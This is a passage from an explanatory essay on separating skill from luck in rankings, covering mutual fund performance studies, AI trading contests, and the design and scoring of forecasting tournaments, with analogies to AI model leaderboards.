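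Funds that perform poorly are still more likely to merge or close. Ganti and colleagues report that 23% of US stock funds in the bottom quarter for 2015–2020 did so during the next five years, compared with 10% in the top quarter. They avoid survivorship bias by ranking every fund that existed at the start of each period.

Fund departures also complicate the comparison with chance. Ganti and colleagues say that 50% of top-half funds should stay in the top half if performance is random, and only 30% did so over two five-year periods. But 36% of the original top-half funds had closed, merged or changed style by then. Among those that remained, 47% were in the top half again, which is much closer to chance.

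Management companies often start funds with their own money and open them to the public only if the early returns are good. Databases may then include the early returns of the funds that opened but not those of the rest. This is equivalent to testing private variants of a model on Arena and publishing only one. Fama and French reduce this bias by ignoring each fund's returns until it holds $5 million.

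### Simulating a world without skill

Another approach is to ask what the whole field would look like if nobody had skill. Fama and French used monthly returns for 3,156 US share funds from January 1984 to September 2006, a period of 273 months:

1. Estimate each fund's alpha, then subtract it from the fund's returns so that its alpha is exactly zero.
2. Draw 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and use the same months for every fund.
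3. Estimate every fund's alpha again from those months, and calculate its t-statistic.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and compare the simulated t-statistics with the real ones.

Using the same months for every fund preserves the tendency of similar funds to do well or badly together. Xu and colleagues keep each row of a benchmark's results intact for the same reason.

The table shows the t-statistics for funds at several percentiles. In the simulation, a fund at the 95th percentile has a t-statistic of 1.68 through luck alone.

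| Percentile | No skill (simulated) | Real, after costs | Real, before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

For returns after costs, an alpha of zero means that the manager has just enough skill to cover the fund's fees and trading costs. Most real funds did worse. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3 percentage points a year over their time in the data, but about 90% of the simulations had a higher 90th percentile. Fama and French conclude that most of these funds had a true alpha below zero. Only the top 2% or 3% of funds matched the simulations.

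Before expenses, the real results were more spread out in both directions than luck alone would produce, so some managers had skill and others made choices that lost money. To estimate how much true alpha varied between funds, Fama and French gave the simulated funds varying amounts of it until the results resembled the real ones. The best match came when alpha had a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 1.75.

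The typical standard error of a fund's alpha was about 3.4 points a year, so the reliability is 1.25²/(1.25² + 3.4²), or about 0.12. A fund with a measured alpha of 5 points before expenses should have a true alpha of about 0.6 points. That wouldn't cover a typical fund's expenses of roughly 1 point a year.

### Why two similar simulations disagreed

Kosowski and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar method. They studied 1,788 funds that had existed for at least five years between 1975 and 2002. Nine of them should have had an alpha above 10 points a year after costs by luck alone, but 29 did. They also estimated that about half of the funds with an alpha above 7 points were skilled.

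Fama and French trace their disagreement with Kosowski and colleagues to three choices. Kosowski and colleagues resampled each fund separately, which loses some of the correlation between funds. They required five years of returns, which favours funds that survived. They also included earlier years, when the evidence of skill was stronger. In their data, the actual 95th percentile of fund performance was higher than the simulated 95th percentile in more than 99% of simulations. When Fama and French redrew the same months for every fund, the figure fell to 82%, and when they also applied their own rules for including funds, it fell to 68%.

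Harvey and Liu tested both methods on artificial data in which they knew which funds were skilled. In one set of simulations, they gave no fund any skill and tested at the 5% level. Kosowski and colleagues' method wrongly found skill in 8.5% to 23.2% of cases, depending on which part of the ranking they examined.

The method of Fama and French had the opposite fault of often missing real skill. When 5% of the funds had an information ratio of 0.75, it detected skill at most 15% of the time, even at the more lenient 10% significance level. At that level, a test that worked perfectly would give a false alarm 10% of the time if no fund were skilled.

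The cause was funds with short records. Because the simulation draws months from the whole period, a fund with 23 months of returns may appear with only 11 in one round. Estimates from so few months can produce very large t-statistics by chance. The simulation then overstates how much extreme luck to expect, which hides real skill.

Harvey and Liu recommend keeping the shared months but leaving out funds with less than five years of data, or discarding implausible t-statistics from the simulations. Leaving out those funds raised the best detection rate from 15% to 22%. The rate remained low because a few skilled funds are hard to pick out among many unskilled ones. The best skilled fund had an average t-statistic of 2.94, while the best unskilled fund had 2.65. With the corrected methods, Harvey and Liu's evidence on real funds falls between the two earlier conclusions.

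Anyone who simulates a leaderboard where ranks depend only on luck has to make the same choices. On Arena, for example, each simulated model should have as many votes as its real counterpart. Giving new models too few votes would exaggerate how high they can rank by luck.

### Estimating how many funds have no skill

A simulation can show that some funds are skilled without showing how many. In 2010, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers developed a method that estimates the number from the funds' p-values. Unlike the basic Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, it doesn't assume that every fund might be unskilled.

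When a fund's true alpha is zero, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Large p-values should therefore come mostly from zero-alpha funds, because funds with a large positive or negative alpha tend to have small ones. Suppose 600 of 2,000 funds have a p-value above 0.6:

1. Zero-alpha funds have a 40% chance of a p-value above 0.6, so there should be about 600/0.4 = 1,500 of them, or 75% of all funds.
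2. About 5% of those 1,500 funds, or 75, should land in the upper 5% tail by luck.
3. If 90 funds are actually in that tail, about 15 of them are skilled.

The false discovery rate among these 90 apparent winners is 75/90, or 83%. The method doesn't identify which funds are skilled, and the estimate of 15 is uncertain. If the funds were independent, the number of lucky winners would typically differ from the expected 75 by about 8, so a surplus of 15 is only modest evidence that any of the 90 are skilled.

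Barras and colleagues applied the method to 2,076 US funds from 1975 to 2006 and estimated that, after costs, about 75% had zero alpha, 24% had negative alpha and less than 1% had positive alpha.

Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou objected in 2019 that the method mistakes many skilled funds for zero-alpha funds. A fund with a small but real alpha often has a large p-value because its record is too short or too noisy to reveal it. Suppose 1,000 funds have zero alpha and another 1,000 have a true alpha equal to one standard error. About 400 of the first group and 253 of the second would have p-values above 0.6. The method would estimate 653/0.4, or about 1,630 zero-alpha funds, instead of 1,000.

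In their simulations, the method misclassified 65% of funds with a true alpha of 2 points above or below zero. Barras and colleagues replied in 2022 that other reasonable settings and data up to 2018 reduced the error to 32%. Because the method still misses some of these funds, its estimated zero-alpha share is best read as an upper estimate. The estimate is more useful when each entrant has a long record.

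An evaluator could use the same calculation to estimate how many of several hundred fine-tuned models really improve on the model they started from. But if that starting model scored low by chance, too many of the fine-tuned models would again look better than it.

### Can skill exist without persistent returns?

Berk and Green (2004) proposed a model in which skilled managers stop beating the market because investors recognise their skill and give them more money. Suppose a manager can earn an alpha of 4 points on a small fund and charges a fee of 1 point. Each additional $100 million lowers the alpha by 1 point, because good ideas run out and large trades move prices. Investors keep adding money as long as they expect to gain, so the fund grows to $300 million. At that size the alpha is 1 point before the fee and zero after it.

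Another manager, who can earn only 2 points on a small fund, ends up managing $100 million. Both funds now give their investors the same return, and their past returns don't help predict which will do better next year. The difference in skill shows up in the funds' size and total fees.

Fama and French doubt that this model describes real funds. It predicts an average alpha of zero after costs, but the funds in their data lagged their benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points a year. They also argue that active investors as a group can't beat the market before costs, since one active investor's gain is another's loss.

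Their evidence on fund size is mixed. The best large funds had lower alphas than the best small ones, as the model predicts. But the worst large funds did at least as badly as the worst small ones, although investors should have withdrawn their money. Kosowski and colleagues found that the top tenth of funds kept some of their advantage, which suggests that it erodes slowly, if at all.

Heavy use of an AI model doesn't reduce its ability to solve the problems on a fixed benchmark, so competition for the answers can't explain a fall in its score on new tasks of the same kind. Its rank can still fall as rivals copy its methods. Similarly, *What Determines Fund Performance Persistence* (2019) found that winning funds were less likely to remain winners where competition was stronger.

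The Berk and Green argument applies much more directly to AI traders than to programs answering mathematics questions, because traders compete for the same opportunities. When one program buys an underpriced contract, the price rises and the opportunity shrinks for the others. A program that answers a mathematics question correctly doesn't make it harder for another to do the same.

### Strategies chosen from many trials

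Traders often test many strategies on past prices and present the best. They usually compare them by Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by the volatility of returns. In 2014 Bailey and López de Prado introduced the deflated Sharpe ratio, which accounts for the number of strategies tried:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²))

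SR is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period and T is the number of periods. SR₀ is the expected Sharpe ratio of the best trial if none of the strategies had skill, and Φ converts the result into a probability, as before. Skewness measures whether large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur.

Suppose a trader reports five years of monthly returns with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, or 0.433 per month. Taken alone, the record is impressive, since the formula gives 0.999 if returns follow a bell curve and SR₀ is set to zero.

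But the trader tried 100 independent strategies. Over five years, a worthless strategy's annual Sharpe ratio varies by luck with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The best of 100 such strategies would average 2.51 standard deviations above zero, which is an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.12, or 0.324 per month. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then 0.79, well below the usual threshold of 0.95. If the returns also have a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, as they might for a strategy that earns small profits and occasionally suffers a large loss, it drops to 0.74.

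The correction depends on an honest count of the trials. AI makes the trials harder to count, because a program can test thousands of strategies overnight and keep only the best. If many of the strategies tested are nearly identical, the effective number of trials is smaller than the total, as with the hidden variants of a model.

### A contest that rewarded unusual portfolios

The M6 competition tested investors on live markets for about a year. Every four weeks, each team chose a portfolio from 50 shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, and the organisers ranked the teams by return relative to volatility. *M6 Investment Challenge* (Staněk, 2024) analysed the 163 teams that took part throughout.

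Staněk first tested whether all the teams could have had the same expected score. The standard test was useless for so many teams over such a short period, because it rejected equality in every simulated contest between equally skilled teams. Staněk corrected it by randomly reversing the teams' positions to create contests without skill. The corrected test gave a p-value of 0.926, so the results were compatible with equal skill.

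But one year was too short to rule out real differences. In a simulated contest, a team whose expected score was nearly twice the market's finished in the top ten only 15% of the time.

The simulations also showed that the portfolio with the best expected score didn't always have the best chance of winning:

| Portfolio | Expected score | Chance of first place | Chance of top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
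| Random positions | 2.96 | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Equal amounts of all 100 assets | 6.37 | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Some real ability to predict returns | 11.76 | 1.5% | 26.9% |
| Designed to finish first | −6.78 | 1.9% | 12.6% |

A portfolio with equal amounts of every asset had more than twice the expected score of one with random positions, but was only a sixth as likely to win. The equal portfolio does about as well as the market, and in a field of 163 someone will nearly always do better.

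The portfolio designed to finish first had no ability to predict prices. Most teams bet mainly on rising prices, so it started by betting mainly on falling ones. If it got ahead, it copied the other teams to protect its lead. If it fell behind, it bet against them again. This gave it a better chance of first place than the team with real predictive ability, but also a high chance of finishing near the bottom. When Staněk replayed the contest with resampled real prices and portfolios, the strategy came first 5.9% of the time, about ten times as often as a typical team.

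The real standings fit this pattern. Across the four quarters and the full year, 24 of the 25 top-five places went to teams that bet on falling prices more than the median team did. These teams were also common at the bottom of the rankings. Some may have bet this way because they expected prices to fall, not to improve their rank, but the contest favoured them either way.

### How much do AI trading results prove?

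In October and November 2025, a company called Nof1 ran the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money for about 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, and four of the six lost money.

Seventeen days is far too short to show skill. Even a trader with an outstanding information ratio of 2 would have an expected t-statistic of 0.43 over that period (2 × √(17/365)). To expect a t-statistic of 2, the trader would need an information ratio above 9. The models also traded the same few currencies, so their results depended heavily on the same price movements. Ranking by profit also favors whoever takes the most risk and gets lucky.

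AI contests could improve on fund studies by running 50 copies of a model on the same live prices and measuring how much its decisions vary, whereas a fund manager can trade through a given year only once. Organisers would still need many separate periods, because all the copies would face the same market.

Stories of large profits need the same scrutiny. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a startup founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. That would be about 57,000 times the original stake. Someone making only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever multiplying their money that much, however they arrange the bets.

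If a million people tried, we might expect up to 17 to succeed by luck. Far fewer have probably tried to build a fortune from $35, so luck is an unlikely explanation if the account is complete and the founder added no other money. Even so, the profits may have come from finding obviously wrong prices faster than other traders, so they wouldn't show that the AI was an unusually accurate forecaster.

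Skill can also become apparent faster on Kalshi than in the stock market, because a program can bet on hundreds of events a week. Suppose a program makes 6,000 independent bets in seven months, paying 50 cents each for contracts worth 52 cents on average. Its expected t-statistic is (0.02/0.5) × √6,000, or about 3.1. If the bets are correlated enough to amount to only 600 independent ones, the expected t-statistic falls to about 1.

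The founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and people with similar programs were competing for the rest. Berk and Green's argument would predict this. A lower return in the next seven months would not show that the first profits were luck. Those profits are also a poor guide to what a new investor would earn.

Astral Codex Ten also describes FutureSearch, a company that says its AI beat the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one designed to be unaffected by the market's movements. Such a portfolio should be compared with cash, so if the market rose, the alpha would be more than 25 points. But how strongly the result suggests skill depends on the portfolio's volatility and the length of its record. Suppose the alpha was 30 points over one year, with a volatility of 20 points. The t-statistic would be 1.5, and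 the best of ten unskilled startups would do about as well on average.

The company says it has also beaten prediction markets by similar margins, which would be useful evidence if the results are independent. Outsiders can't see how many other startups tried the same thing and lost money. A trader could remove much of this doubt by naming an account, its benchmark and an end date in advance, and publishing every trade.

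## Does the most accurate forecaster usually win a forecasting contest?

The most accurate forecaster in a large contest often loses to someone less accurate but luckier, even though they are more likely than not to beat any single rival. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest of realistic size in which the very best forecasters never won.

### The expected score

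Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so its average over the two outcomes is:

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the same for every forecaster, because it comes from the uncertainty of the event. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. If the true chance of rain is 70% and a forecaster says 60%, their expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22.

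Adding up n questions gives Aldous's formula for the expected total:

expected total = sum of p(1 − p) over all questions + nσ²

Here σ is the forecaster's root-mean-square error, the typical distance between their probabilities and the true ones. Only nσ² differs between contestants, so the contestant with the smallest σ has the best expected score.

### Aldous's simulated tournament

Aldous simulated 100 questions, ten at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. Someone who knew these probabilities would average 16.75 points. Each simulated contestant had a fixed error σ and missed the true probability by that amount on every question, up or down at random, with forecasts kept between 0 and 1.

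One-on-one, the more accurate forecaster usually won:

| Error of the better forecaster | Error of the rival | Better forecaster wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 73% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 87% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 77% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 92% |

Aldous then entered 300 contestants in the same tournament, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, with an error of about 0.10.

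### Why a nearly perfect forecaster loses

A simpler contest has 100 tosses of a fair coin. The perfect forecaster says 50% every time and always scores a total of 25. A rival says 40% or 60% at random on each toss, scoring 0.16 when the forecast leans the right way and 0.36 when it leans the wrong way. The rival's total averages 26, with a standard deviation of 1.0 (Aldous gives 0.98). To beat the perfect forecaster, the rival needs at least 56 forecasts to lean the right way, which happens about one time in seven.

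With ten such rivals, there is a 77% chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster. With 100, at least one almost certainly will, and the best of them should score about 23.5.

Adding more perfect forecasters wouldn't improve their chance of winning, because they would all forecast 50% and score 25. In Aldous's tournament, the most accurate contestants make almost the same forecasts and get almost the same score, as if they were a single entrant. Less accurate contestants err in different directions, so as a group they have many separate chances of a lucky score.

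A contestant's luck grows in proportion to their error, but the penalty grows with the square of the error. In Aldous's tournament, an error of σ costs 100σ² points on average, and luck moves the contestant's score relative to the perfect forecaster's by about 8.2σ. The table applies this to contestants whose luck is 2.5 standard deviations better than average, about what we would expect from the luckiest of 100:

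| Error | Average penalty | Gain from luck | Lead over the perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.15 | 2.25 | 3.07 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 4.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 5.12 | −1.13 |

The lead is largest at an error of about 0.10, where Aldous found the most likely winner. Adding questions helps more accurate forecasters, but the benefit grows slowly. With 400 questions instead of 100, the error that gives the best chance of a lucky win would still be about 0.05.

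### When the paradox fades

This result depends on having contestants who know the true probabilities almost exactly. When Aldous raised the range of errors in steps, up to 0.15–0.45, the most accurate contestants soon became the most likely to win. The table suggests that once the best forecaster's error is about 0.10, any further error worsens a contestant's score by more than luck is likely to offset. Even then, Aldous found that the winners were less concentrated among the very best forecasters than one might expect.

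The most accurate contestant's chance of winning also depends on whether contestants err in the same direction. If they all overestimate probabilities, the most accurate one has a fairly good chance, because fewer events than expected may happen, which would hurt everyone else's scores more. If half overestimate and half underestimate, one of the most accurate contestants will probably win when about as many events happen as the true probabilities imply. Otherwise, someone whose bias happens to match the outcomes may win.

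Aldous acknowledges that the simulation makes two unrealistic assumptions, that contestants have no general tendency to forecast too high or too low and that their errors are independent across questions and people. Real contestants read much of the same evidence, so they tend to make the same mistakes. This leaves fewer distinct sets of forecasts, so there may be far fewer chances for someone to win by luck among 300 real people than among 300 simulated ones.

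The simulation therefore doesn't measure how often the best forecaster loses in practice, but it shows that winning a 100-question contest may be weak evidence of skill. Aldous raises the same doubt about how superforecasters are selected.

### How many questions are enough?

MacKay separates luck from skill in the Brier score for a single question:

score = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2q)(X − p) + (q − p)²

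X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The middle term is the luck, which MacKay calls exposure. It averages to zero over the possible outcomes. The last term is the penalty for inaccuracy, as before.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and a forecaster says 90%. The unavoidable part of the score is 0.09 and the penalty is zero. If the event happens, the exposure is −0.08 and the score is 0.01. If it doesn't, the exposure is +0.72 and the score is 0.81. Someone who always says 50% has no exposure.

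When two people answer the same questions, much of the luck in their scores is shared and cancels when the scores are compared. MacKay shows that if their forecasts typically differ by δ, luck gives the gap between their average scores over N questions a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. Organisers can calculate this limit without knowing any true probabilities. For forecasts that differ by 0.1 on 100 questions, the limit is 0.01, and doubling it gives the 0.02 margin in MacKay's rule of thumb. With a typical difference of 0.05 and 400 questions, the same doubling gives a margin of 0.005.

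The same approach gives the number of questions needed for the better of two forecasters to have a 95% chance of winning. If their errors are a and b, independent of each other, and the true probabilities are near 50%, the number is:

N = 1.645² × (a² + b²) / (b² − a²)²

| Errors of the two forecasters | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.10 | 270 |
| 0 and 0.05 | 1,080 |
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 600 |
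| 0.10 and 0.15 | 560 |
| 0.10 and 0.11 | 13,600 |

A contest with Aldous's wider mix of probabilities would need about a third fewer questions. But the winner has to beat everyone. If the best forecaster faces 299 rivals instead of one, each with the same error as that one rival, a Bonferroni correction suggests that about five times as many questions would be enough. Few contests have that many, and separating closely matched leaders would take many more.

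### The 2018 World Cup contest

Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues ran an online contest in which people gave probabilities for a win, a draw or a loss in each of the 64 matches of the 2018 men's World Cup (*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup*, 2020). Of the 511 people who registered, 57 forecast every match. A statistical model won with an average of 72.7 points out of 100 per match, just ahead of another model with 72.6. Giving each result a one-in-three chance would have scored 66.7.

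Inácio and colleagues tested how much luck the win required by treating the winner's forecasts as the true probabilities. They simulated the tournament's results 100,000 times and scored everyone's original forecasts against each set of results. The winner was by definition the best possible forecaster in these simulations, but came first in only 28% of them.

They repeated this with the forecasts of the other leading entries:

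| Entry | First place if its own forecasts were exactly right | Average place |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 28.2% | 4.7 |
| Second | 37.4% | 4.3 |
| Third | 5.8% | 5.8 |
| Fourth | 9.1% | 5.6 |

The third entry averaged the odds from several betting websites. Even when its probabilities were perfect, it rarely won, though its average rank was only slightly worse than the others'. Its forecasts were probably close to those of other good entrants, so someone whose forecasts differed slightly in a lucky direction usually finished ahead.

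Inácio and colleagues then simulated longer contests by drawing repeatedly from the same 64 matches. If its own forecasts were correct, the actual winner would need about 576 matches for a 95% chance of coming first, and the third entry would need about 1,024. These figures assume that match results are independent and that the people who completed the contest are typical of those who would enter a longer one.

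The contest also showed that a forecaster's current rank can be weak evidence of skill. Inácio and colleagues tested a strategy of copying whoever was in the lead before each match, and it ranked 40th out of 71 entries, which included the contestants and several artificial strategies. Averaging the forecasts of the current top 20 came 17th, and averaging everyone's forecasts tied for 12th.

### Why prizes encourage exaggeration

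The calculations so far assume that contestants state the probabilities they believe. Proper scoring rules encourage this if organisers pay contestants in proportion to their scores. But most contests reward only the top places, so contestants care about finishing ahead of their rivals, and stating what they believe may not be the best way to do that.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two people forecasting a single event. The first thinks it has an 80% chance of happening, and the second thinks 90%. If both are honest, the first person wins only if the event doesn't happen. If the first person says 95% instead, they win whenever it does happen. This worsens their expected squared error from 0.16 to about 0.18 but raises their own estimate of their chance of winning from 20% to 80%.

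Contestants do use such tactics. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games, told the company that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a top-five place. The M6 contest similarly favoured portfolios that differed from everyone else's.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, estimated how much a contestant can gain by distorting their forecasts. They simulated a five-question contest under Metaculus's scoring rule, with one contestant who knew the correct probabilities and 30 others. That contestant finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% after distorting one forecast and 17.3% after distorting two. The incentive to distort any one forecast was much weaker in contests with about ten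 or more questions.

The best tactic also depends on what other contestants do. In *Competing in a Prediction Tournament* (2026), a bachelor's thesis, den Rooijen added exaggeration to Aldous's simulated tournament. One version of the best-performing strategy turns a forecast of 20% into about 10%, and 80% into about 90%. Accurate contestants won more often with this kind of strategy if everyone else was honest, but did better with honesty if all their opponents exaggerated. The least accurate contestants did best without exaggerating in every situation den Rooijen tested.

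### Leaders have a reason to be cautious

A clear favourite may improve their chance of winning by making less extreme forecasts. Suppose you know that each of 100 events has a 70% chance of happening, while your rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. If you honestly say 70%, you beat them if more than 60 of the events happen, which has a probability of about 98%. If you say 60% instead, you win if more than 55 happen, and the probability rises to about 99.9%. Your expected score gets worse, but bad luck is less likely to cost you the lead.

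Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that this incentive to report dishonestly can persist however many questions a contest has. They present the result as a counterexample to the common belief, shared by Aldous, that honesty is best in the long run. They also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they could win and are unsure enough about their opponent's forecasts and the outcomes. These conditions are more likely to hold when the contest is short enough that the better forecaster isn't almost certain to win.

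While leading the 2010 World Cup contest, MacKay made more cautious forecasts for the last few games to protect the lead, then noticed that they almost matched the bookmakers' odds. The runner-up had been using those odds all along. MacKay recommends collecting every forecast before the first match, so that contestants can't adjust to the standings. This wouldn't stop someone from planning an exaggerated entry in advance, as Landgraf did.

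A badly designed scoring rule can also reward dishonesty even without a prize for the top places. Sempere and Lawsen found this problem on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site averaged a forecaster's scores over the time a question was open, so an early forecast counted for much more if the question closed early. If an event had a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise closed after a year, a forecaster who believed 10% would have gotten the best expected score by forecasting 74% for the first two weeks and 0% after that.

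### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best strategy if its winner depends only on the forecasts and outcomes. They therefore add a lottery. For a single event with n contestants, their mechanism, called ELF, gives each one this chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

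The score here is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. A contestant can't affect the others' scores, so they can improve their chance of winning only by improving their own expected score. Since the scoring rule is proper, they do that by reporting the probabilities they believe.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the most accurate forecaster can't win. The true probability of an event is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. In an ordinary contest, Bob gets the best score if the event happens, and Charlie gets it if the event doesn't. Alice could raise her chance of winning from zero to 50% by saying 100%.

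With ELF, suppose the event happens. The scores are 0.75 for Alice, 0.99 for Bob and 0.19 for Charlie. Alice's chance of winning is 1/3 + 1/3 × (0.75 − 0.59), or 38.7%, and it is the same if the event doesn't happen. If she said 100%, her chance would average only 30.3%:

| Alice's forecast | Ordinary contest | ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0% | 38.7% |
| 100% (exaggerated) | 50% | 30.3% |

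Alice now has a reason to be honest, but she still loses 61% of the time to people who know much less. The lottery's result is even more random in larger contests. With 100 contestants, no one can have more than a 2% chance of winning a single-event lottery.

For contests with several independent events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%. Honesty is the best strategy if contestants also believe that the events, and other people's forecasts of them, are independent from one event to the next.

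But when a lottery decides each event, it can take a very large number of events to identify the best forecaster. Suppose one of 100 contestants is always right with complete certainty and the other 99 are always completely wrong. An ordinary contest would identify the best forecaster after one question. With lotteries, the best forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each event, and each of the others has a chance of just under 1%. After 100 events, the best forecaster would have won two on average, and at least one of the other 99 would usually have won four or more.

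Frongillo and colleagues calculated how many questions are enough in the worst case. Suppose organisers want a 95% chance of choosing someone whose expected score is within 0.1 of the best. For 100 honest contestants, their formulas give about 1,500 questions for an ordinary contest and about 444,000 for the lotteries. Doubling the number of contestants adds about 140 questions to the ordinary contest but more than doubles the number for the lotteries. Real contests may need far fewer questions than the formulas give, but the lotteries are still much less efficient when there are many contestants.

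Frongillo and colleagues also propose a compromise that uses a machine learning method to choose the winner with a controlled amount of randomness. It guarantees only that contestants do best by reporting forecasts close to their true beliefs, but the number of questions it needs grows as slowly with the number of contestants as in an ordinary contest.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, say that, as far as they know, no significant contest has used either kind of randomised mechanism. They suggest that organisers dislike leaving the winner to chance. Their own method reduces luck by changing what the forecasts are scored against:

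1. Use ordinary scores to find the most accurate of a contestant's rivals, such as the top 5%.
2. Average those rivals' forecasts for each question.
3. Score the contestant by the squared distance from that average instead of from the outcome.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 5% but happens anyway. A forecaster who said 6% gets a very poor ordinary score, but WOMAC gives that forecaster an almost perfect score if the best rivals' forecasts averaged 4%.

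Srinivasan and colleagues tested the WOMAC scoring method on the answers of 1,683 people to 50 questions in Astral Codex Ten's 2023 forecasting contest. They repeatedly scored people on 5 to 40 of the questions, using both WOMAC and ordinary scoring, then checked how well each score predicted people's ordinary scores on ten other questions. WOMAC scores predicted them better, both in this contest and in a second one with 304 forecasters.

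These tests used old forecasts, so they can't show how people would behave if a prize depended on WOMAC. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium when organisers score forecasts against the true probabilities, but not when they score them against an average of rivals' forecasts. The method would also penalise anyone with better information than the best rivals, because it would treat their more accurate forecast as an error.

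## Do the best human forecasters stay at the top?

The most accurate human forecasters usually stay well above average, but skill alone would not keep most of them in the top few per cent. Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran as an entry in a 2011–2015 tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The project recruited more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016, *Superforecasting*). Five university-led teams competed at first, but IARPA stopped funding the other four after the second year (Luckbox, *The Superforecasters*).

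### How the project chose its superforecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project randomly assigned its 2,246 initial participants to 12 conditions, which combined different kinds of training with different ways of working. Some people forecast alone, some saw the crowd's forecasts, some worked in teams and some traded in a prediction market.

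After 85 questions had closed, the project put the five best performers from each condition, 60 people in all, into five elite teams of 12 for the second year. It called them superforecasters and described them as the top 2%, although 60 out of 2,246 is closer to 3%. Because each person competed only against others in the same condition, they weren't necessarily the 60 best overall.

The project's Brier scores add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so they are twice as large as those in earlier sections. In the second year, the average scores depended on when people made their forecasts:

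| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained members of ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were more accurate in a question's first week than the trained teams were in the middle of its life.

### How much of the lead carried over?

Mellers and colleagues reasoned that if luck had produced the top scores, the superforecasters would fall back towards the average in the second year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports no evidence of such a fall for two years in a row.

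AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports, citing Tetlock's book with Dan Gardner, that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next and that the correlation between all forecasters' performance in consecutive years was 0.65. In an accompanying post, AI Impacts says there was some regression to the mean.

A correlation of 0.65 between years would normally produce a lot of regression to the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the first year and should average about 1.6 in the second. Only about 27% of them should still be in the top 2%. For skill alone to keep 70% of them there, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. Either the elite teams made their members more accurate, or it was easier to keep the title than to earn it.

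*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports lower correlations between ranks on the project's leaderboards, 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. At a correlation of 0.40, only about 12% of the top 2% would stay in the top 2% the next season. These leaderboards compared people within the same experimental condition. If the 0.65 figure combined conditions, lasting advantages such as training would have raised it.

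The project's prediction markets ranked forecasters by earnings, and these ranks correlated at only 0.25 and 0.18. As with investment funds, profits were a less reliable guide to skill than accuracy scores.

### Selection and treatment

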